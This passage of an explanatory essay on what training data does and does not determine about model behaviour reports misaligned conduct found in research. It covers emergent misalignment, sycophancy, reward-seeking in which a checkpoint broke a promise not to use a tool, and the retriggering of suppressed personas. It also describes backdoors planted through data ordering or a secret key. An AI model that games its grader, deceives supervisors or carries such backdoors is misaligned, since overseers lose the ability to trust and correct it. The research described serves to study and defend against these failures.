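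Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. A language model's error on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the error falls from about 4.6 to 0.1. Training then has little error to correct, so it does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Consistent with this explanation, instructions that didn't mention the trait had little effect, even when they were otherwise worded similarly.

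The technique also worked on insecure code. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that the legitimate requests in Betley's comparison worked the same way, by giving the model a reason for the code.

The effect of an instruction depends on what the model has already learned. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although a model without the earlier training would not have associated Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction about capitals. The researchers do not know why the two differed.

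Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation, too, can leave unwanted behaviour that a trigger brings out. The triggers are hard to guess. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the same prompt did not have this effect on the original model. The researchers also inoculated ten models against the Hitler persona with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them when the test included no such instruction. But telling the models "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at substantial rates.

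The ten models differed only in their random seeds. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never gave Hitler as their name, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the data, because it was the same for every model. A second inoculation sentence suppressed the persona in every run unless the test used wording very close to that sentence. Dubiński and colleagues caution against drawing a general pattern from two sentences.

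A trigger's effect may depend more on the internal activity it causes in the model than on its wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their internal activity resembles that of the inoculation instruction. This similarity predicts a prompt's strength better than comparisons of the text alone. A newer form of inoculation, described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), uses an invented word for quarantine in the training instructions but has the same weakness. Mentioning ordinary quarantine in the prompt raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on the subject of the harmful training data, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other subjects.

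### Characters learned from earlier text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the models for the broader rule. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked out the 1,000 features (of 2.1 million) whose activity had grown most, and tried strengthening and weakening each.

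Ten of these features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

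This suggests how training on a few thousand pieces of code could change a model so much. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over flawed code without mentioning the flaws, so training can reduce the error on such examples by making the model more likely to write as a villain. The model then also expresses a villain's opinions about humanity. When a teacher has asked for the flawed code, the request explains the flaws, so training can reduce the error without making the model more villainous.

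In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. If this account is right, a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data can trigger behaviour that the model learned from stories in a dataset the company did not choose.

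The word "persona" may make the change sound shallower than it is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. They set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a historical figure raised the scores of falsehoods that the figure would have believed by only 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The probes may be detecting something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, so the change would involve more than strengthening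 one bad character.

### Whether known side effects become tools

A defender of control through data could reply that these findings add to a developer's power. Developers who know that insecure code makes a model malicious, and that one added sentence mostly prevents this, can avoid such code and use the sentence. This reply has considerable merit. Inoculation prompting came from such knowledge, and Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in training its own models. Repair can also take little data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%.

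It is hard to know when a tool has worked. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions, so mixing seemed to have removed the misalignment. But when they told the models to write each answer as text inside a Python program, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. On some questions, adding more insecure code made the models less misaligned, and this held across six seeds. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better. The rate with the programming format was then 0.41%, though that was still ten times the rate without the format.

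Examining a model's internals can give an earlier warning than these tests. In Wang and colleagues' data mixtures, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. But a developer can get this warning only after training, and needs access to the model's internals as well as the data.

Developers can use a side effect as a control only if they know before training what the data will do. Nobody has reported predicting emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues write that it surprised even researchers in the field, and researchers found the misalignment left in the models trained on legitimate requests only when they tested the finished models with new prompts. Tan and colleagues had more success predicting the effects of inoculation, since they named a trait in advance and the instruction suppressed it.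 But they did not foresee that an instruction about Spanish would also make GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well.

Some regularities have since appeared. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. The two rates followed nearly the same line for all the models:

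z(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × z(rate on the training subject)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time, and a model at 84% on medicine would be at 54% on repairs. For a model left out of the fit, the line typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery.

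This is real prediction, but it relies on the behaviour of a model that someone has already trained. The results also point to a control other than data. Changing the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the line, so they spread less unsafe advice only by learning less of it. Updating only the last few layers flattened the line for unsafe advice but made almost no difference for flattery. The choice of which layers to update is part of c in the formula weights = A(D, c, s).

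Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, looked for a way to predict, before fine-tuning, how closely a habit would stay tied to the instruction it was trained under. They taught models four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different standing instructions. The goblin habit was based on a real case at OpenAI, where training rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and the metaphors spread to conversations where they did not belong. The researchers measured how far each instruction moved a model's internal activity from its usual state. The larger this shift, the more closely the habit stayed tied to the instruction, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly predicts misalignment scores from internal activity recorded before narrow fine-tuning. Both methods need access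 to the model's internals.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that earlier data can change how far a later lesson spreads. Flattery taught under a "playful" instruction was normally 26 percentage points more common under that instruction than under others. They then used ordinary web text to train a model to respond to the playful instruction as it would by default. When they taught this model flattery under the same instruction, the flattery spread so widely that the gap shrank to about 6 points. A developer who had only the flattery examples could not have told which model had received the earlier training.

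In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of prediction from data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and asked forecasters which of 16 kinds of bad behaviour would become clearly more common. Leading language models, given 100 examples from the dataset and a description of the model, scored only 0.48 to 0.65 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. A purpose-built system scored 0.80 on datasets and stronger models it had not seen. It combines an AI reader's judgement of how strongly and broadly the data push towards bad behaviour, how often each behaviour had emerged in earlier training runs, and how prone the model already was to it.

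On a test with equal numbers of yes and no cases, this system was right about 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues also used its forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but in longer simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

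## Reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data

Nearly all the training data described so far existed before training began, so developers could read it beforehand, even if they had written little of it. Leading language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces most of its training data as it trains.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT. After fine-tuning a model on good sample answers, developers give it prompts, and a grader scores each response it writes. They then update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated model writes the next batch. The grader can be a program that runs tests on code, a second model that predicts what people will like, or a weighted mix of several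 signals.

In the formula weights = A(D, c, s), the developer could choose the training data D in advance. In reinforcement learning, D is the record of scored attempts, which grows as training goes on:

attempts = current model applied to the tasks, with some chance

scores = grader applied to the attempts

next model = current model, updated on the attempts and scores

The developer picks the tasks, the grader and the starting model, but the model produces the attempts it learns from. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary training draws on a fixed distribution of data, whereas in reinforcement learning every update to the model changes the data that come next.

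Pope listed the power to assign the exact reward for each action among a developer's advantages. Developers have that power only over actions the model takes.

### A method the model never tries

Suppose the bank trains an agent, a model that works through a task step by step using software tools, to check the incomes on application forms. Method A compares the form with the applicant's payslip and gets the right answer 80% of the time. Method B looks up the salary payments in the applicant's account and is always right. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the starting model always uses A, every scored attempt will use A. Training may make the agent better at reading payslips, but the data will contain nothing about B, so the agent will keep using the worse method even though the grader scores every answer correctly.

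A simple formula for how common a method becomes shows why:

change in share ≈ step size × share × (method's average score − overall average score)

If the agent uses B in 1% of its attempts, the average score is 0.802 and B scores 0.198 above it. With a step size of 1, B's share rises to about 1.2% after one round and passes 50% after about 25 rounds. If B's share is zero, it stays at zero however good B is. A tiny share is nearly as bad, because an agent that would use B once in a million attempts has only about a 4% chance of using it even once in 40,000 attempts.

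*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more elaborate equation of this type for language models that train on problems with checkable answers. According to the equation, training can make a correct strategy rarer if the strategy is hard and specialised, because easier, more general strategies take some of its share. Bad luck can also make a correct strategy rarer. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", in which a learner neglects an option after one bad early result. If the bank's agent looks up the wrong account the first few times it tries B, B's share shrinks, and the agent has fewer chances to get B right later.

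A developer who knows about B can fix this. The bank could fine-tune the agent on demonstrations of B before reinforcement learning, or add applications without a payslip. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, studies how the starting model affects what reinforcement learning amplifies, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. On this view, much of a developer's control over reinforcement learning comes from the ordinary training data used before it. But reinforcement learning is attractive partly because models can find methods their developers did not think of, and developers cannot write demonstrations of those methods in advance.

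The loop can also amplify random differences between training runs. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order, and every run ended somewhat differently. The untrained model always identified itself correctly, while the trained ones took on identities ranging from another company's model to the "Guardian Angel of China". This toy project is an extreme case because Zhong also gave up control of the grader by having the model score its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria.

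### Rewards for things nobody meant to reward

The same formula applies to any feature of the attempts, including ones the developer never thought about. If attempts with the feature score above average, the feature spreads. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a feature that spread this way reached the public.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's earlier statement,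 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Most of the tests before release had gone well, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably shared the fault in the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. After a weekend of monitoring, the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later worked out the cause by reviewing what the update had changed. It called this explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have been a more direct test.

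By pressing the rating buttons, users had in effect become part of the grader. They did not control the model in any useful sense, because none of them was choosing how it would treat other users. OpenAI had chosen to use their ratings without knowing which behaviour those ratings would favour.

OpenAI traced the second case, the goblin habit that Zhao and colleagues imitated in their experiment, much more precisely. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming.

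The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It had an unintended tendency to give higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

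That explained the mentions of goblins in the Nerdy personality but not the ones elsewhere. The training software applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, yet as goblins became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. Reinforcement learning had changed behaviour outside the situation that produced the reward, much as fine-tuning on insecure code did. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop that can form when one model's rewarded responses become sample answers for further fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more common.

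OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These are all changes to data or graders, so the case partly supports Pope, who argued that developers can inspect training data and find the source of a problem. But OpenAI had to notice the problem first, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the source. The new model also had the habit, and OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to suppress it.

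### The same actions from different motives

Even when a grader rewards exactly the right actions, the developer cannot tell from the scored attempts why the model takes them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model. The agent might write working code because the user wants it or because the grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, an agent with either motive writes the same code, gets the same score and receives the same kind of update.

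"Motive" here need not imply feelings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can get high rewards without reward-seeking if it learns habits that happen to score well and never represents a grader.

When a model learns the wrong rule, developers usually add training tasks on which the right and wrong rules lead to different scores. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere would penalise that habit. This remedy may not work on a model that seeks reward, because if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it gets a high score on any task the developer adds. Its behaviour differs from that of a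 model that learned the right rule when no grader is present, when the grader makes mistakes, or when the reward-seeking model is wrong about what the grader rewards.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives even less than its actions. It treats this as both a risk and an opportunity, since a developer might be able to preserve good motives in a model even while training it on tasks that reward bad behaviour.

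### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two motives apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt that stated the grader's preference, or recognise it as a test. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used more double quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

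The documents need to describe both preferences because, in early trials where they described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the others agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, having trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

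They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whether against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little across checkpoints, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

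The most striking result comes from a task that tests honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke the promise after learning from the documents that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
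| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of these documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty was enough for it to keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only the 9% would think the model honest, but its honesty depended on that belief about the grader and would disappear if the belief changed.

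Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results come from unfinished models and invented documents, and the researchers cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favoured the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a small project for a training course, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

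### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to treat such questions mathematically. It offers a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that variety in training is one such pressure, with more varied training making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

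Suppose a developer is limited to 10,000 attempts. If these are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 1,000 attempts, but with 1,000 kinds it can do so in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts either way, so its advantage over the narrow trick grows with the variety of tasks.

In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability means that variety must be multiplied by about the same factor for it to still dominate.

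Readers of the post objected that arithmetic and abstract reasoning also work across many tasks without being forms of reward-seeking, and the same is true of trying to do what the user wants. If graders reward exactly that, varied training gives no reason to expect reward-seeking instead, but reward-seeking scores higher when graders make mistakes. A developer who broadens training therefore needs accurate graders for every new kind of task, but OpenAI found the faults in its thumbs-up signal and its Nerdy reward only after models trained on them had reached users.

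## What training data leave open: chance, order and the trainer's other choices

Researchers have tested in many ways Betker's claim that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. They keep the training data D fixed in the formula weights = A(D, c, s) and vary chance s or the developer's other choices c. How far the claim holds depends a good deal on which behaviour they measure.

### Many models that fit the same records

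Suppose every borrower in the bank's records had spent the same number of years at their current address as in their current job. A simple model multiplies the years in the job by one weight and the years at the address by another, then adds the results. It fits the records best when the two weights add up to 1, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit exactly as well as 0.2 and 0.8.

Because the two inputs are always equal in the records, every gradient update moves both weights by the same amount, so training preserves any initial difference between them. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 finish at 0.6 and 0.4, while weights that start at −0.1 and 0.5 finish at 0.2 and 0.8. The two models' scores match for everyone in the records, but an applicant who has ten years in one job and moved house last week gets 6 points from the first model and 2 from the second. The applicant's score therefore depends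 on chance. If the developer adds a small penalty on large weights, both weights end up near 0.5 wherever they start, and the score depends on the developer's settings instead.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer kept out of training. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

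Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous, and anyone who trains on those photographs should expect the same fault. When training is underspecified, models trained in the same way can have different faults. D'Amour and colleagues varied arbitrary details such as the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Some of the resulting models did equally well on the ordinary test but differed under conditions it did not cover. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A model that works as intended may well be among those that fit the data, but the developer can't count on getting it.

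In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model can do well on the ordinary test by treating a sentence as implied by any other that contains all its words. On the swapped pairs, the copies scored from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

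The data did not determine how much a model would rely on this shortcut. They did determine much else, since the copies scored similarly on five of the test's six broad categories. McCoy and colleagues think that reducing the variation may require a learner with stronger built-in preferences, which would be a change to c.

### Refusals in 150 models

BERT is tiny by current standards, and Betker's claim covers only models that are large enough. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on more modern models, of whether two models trained on the same data would fail to refuse the same harmful requests.

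The researchers began with openly released models that had been through pretraining only. The models covered 25 data recipes, each a particular source of text with its own filtering and mixing, and three pretraining seeds for each recipe. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, the later stages that teach a model to behave as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice per model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

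Each model responded 20 times to each of about 3,200 requests, and an automatic classifier judged which responses were refusals. This gives every model a list of about 3,200 rates showing how often it failed to refuse each request. The correlation between two models' lists is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Chang and colleagues corrected the correlation for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per request.

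| What the two models had in common before post-training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations were in the same order for all 25 recipes. The researchers identified a model's pretraining run from all 75 every time, using its list of rates and the other copy from the same run. They identified the data recipe from models of an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 cases.

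Data mattered more for how often a model failed than for which requests it failed on. The recipe explained 49% of the variance in the models' overall failure rates, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%. These estimates are rough, and the recipe's share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. Still, a developer who picks the recipe seems to have real influence over the overall rate, though it takes several runs to see it. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

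A defender of Betker could fairly object that the recipes weren't very different, since all of them are large collections of general text and every model went through the same safety training. Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AIs, which changed their models' choices far more than a switch between two web collections would. The 150 models show that chance can outweigh a moderate change of data, but they don't show how it compares with a drastic one.

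Recording the seed does not help much either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The resulting models had a correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the 0.984 for copies of one run. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. These differences can grow over a long training run. The s in the formula therefore stands for this variation as well as the seed.

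The classifier missed some refusals, which could have distorted the result. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found a smaller gap in the same direction. The larger limitation is that none of the models has more than 1 billion weights. Repeating the study with bigger models would take a lot of computing. According to Chang and colleagues, each of ten earlier runs with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on a single high-end processor.

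### Whether larger models converge

In theory, chance should make language models differ less as they improve. Two models that perfectly predicted the probabilities of the next word in the same source text would give identical probabilities.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) checked whether this happens during training. They compared models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds per size, and measured how much their next-word probabilities differed.

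At first the models are alike because they all assign every word about the same probability. They become more alike between steps 16 and 256, when they learn how common each word is. Then, until about step 2,000, they diverge sharply as each starts to use a word's context in its own way. Their predictions keep getting better during this phase, so the models are improving in different ways. After that, they slowly grow more alike again.

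The larger models converged again faster. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. This supports Betker's condition about size, at least within the range that Fehlauer and colleagues tested. The models largely agreed on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they were further apart after training than before it.

Models can also have similar average accuracy but give different answers to individual questions. The models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied come from *PolyPythias*, a set of 50 pretraining runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled. Models of the same size had similar overall accuracy across seeds, but their agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in error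 during training. Such outliers are not rare in small experiments. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Three of them failed to reach the quality of the other five.

How much further would size take this? Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the disagreement in several families of models, including five whose members differ only in their seeds. It shrinks roughly according to this rule:

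disagreement ≈ constant × (number of weights)^−γ

They estimate γ at between 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times as large therefore has 17% to 37% less disagreement between seeds. Even at the upper estimate, halving the disagreement takes a model 32 times as large. In the model family where they could vary the amount of training text, adding more made little difference beyond a fairly modest amount. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

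So larger models do disagree less, as Betker expected, but the disagreement shrinks slowly. The rest of their error falls faster, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the error that remains.

Sharing part of the training reduces disagreement between models more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models together at first, then separately, with the remaining examples in different orders. If the runs separate halfway, their fitted rule predicts about 63% less disagreement than between fully independent runs. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' figure of 0.984 for models that shared all of their pretraining. A bank that fine-tunes another company's model also gets the chance effects of that company's training run, and gets the same ones each time it starts from the same weights.

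The evidence is better for image generators, which were Betker's own examples. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared seven popular diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, and found that they turn the same noise into similar images despite different architectures and training procedures. Even models trained on two halves of a dataset with no images in common can produce very similar pictures. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes this to simple statistics. For much of the process, a model's output is close to what could be calculated from just the average image and how the pixels vary together, and these are almost the same in both halves. If so, the models converge on a property of the whole collection, and particular files matter little.

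Language models haven't reached that point in the tests available. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data was fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model with 35 billion weights, fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The researchers ran the same configuration with three seeds. Average accuracy was 76.2% with one seed and 68.7% with another, and the variation between seeds was greater than the effect of any change they tried to the data or recipe. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, in traces of similar length. The training examples had determined the behaviour they demonstrated most directly, but accuracy still depended partly on the seed. The model's design sends each word through only some of its weights, which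 may have made it more sensitive to the seed.

### The order of the examples

The developer can leave the order of the examples to chance, but someone can also choose it. That choice can matter because each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 5, and two training examples. The first example moves the weight halfway to 0, and the second moves it halfway to 10. In that order, the weight goes to 2.5 and then to 6.25. In the reverse order, it goes to 7.5 and then to 3.75. Both orders use the same data, but the results differ because the later example has more influence.

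*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed how much harm an attacker can do by reordering training data. The attacker controls only the software that feeds examples to the training process, and changes no examples or labels. The attacker uses a second, smaller model, trained alongside the real one, to find which examples are hard, and sorts the data accordingly.

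Rearranging whole batches, the small groups of examples used for each update, lowered an image classifier's accuracy from about 91% to between 78% and 80%. Rearranging individual examples across batches lowered it to about 30% or less. The first method did not affect a classifier of news articles, but the second lowered its accuracy by 25 percentage points or more in most cases. Ordinary training assumes that each batch is a fair sample of the data, and the rearrangement breaks that assumption.

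Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors by choosing which genuine examples went into a batch. A suitable selection can push the weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned examples would. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker had access to the model and 68% when the attacker did not, though both figures varied widely between attempts. With openly poisoned data, it worked 99% of the time. The study tested only small models, nothing like a modern language model. Still, the result suggests that checking the files may not be enough to establish control, since every file here was genuine.

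One could count the order as part of the data by defining D as a sequence of examples. This is reasonable, but it changes who controls D. The bank may choose all 200,000 records while a contractor's software sets their order in training.

Order can matter without an attacker. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with about 1 billion weights. Each copy finished its pretraining on a different kind of text, which made up only about 1% of the total. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text in which criticism or a revision followed unsafe draft answers. All six then received identical fine-tuning and scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions.

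A developer who tested the six copies after fine-tuning would have had no reason to prefer one over another. Differences appeared in the next stage, which trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage made all the copies refuse harmful requests less often, but the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points for the copy that had ended on web text and by 24 for the copy that had ended on safety text. The benefit of the safety text disappeared when other text followed it, although the model had seen the same material. The benefit also nearly disappeared when the final portion was a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training, so a developer of a large model would need a much larger final portion.

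### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The random numbers in training are harmless as long as nobody has chosen them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest trainer can do with them. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

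They prove two main results. The first applies when the bank can submit as many applications as it likes but cannot examine the model's workings. If secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online security already relies on, a trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. A tester is efficient if the time it needs does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

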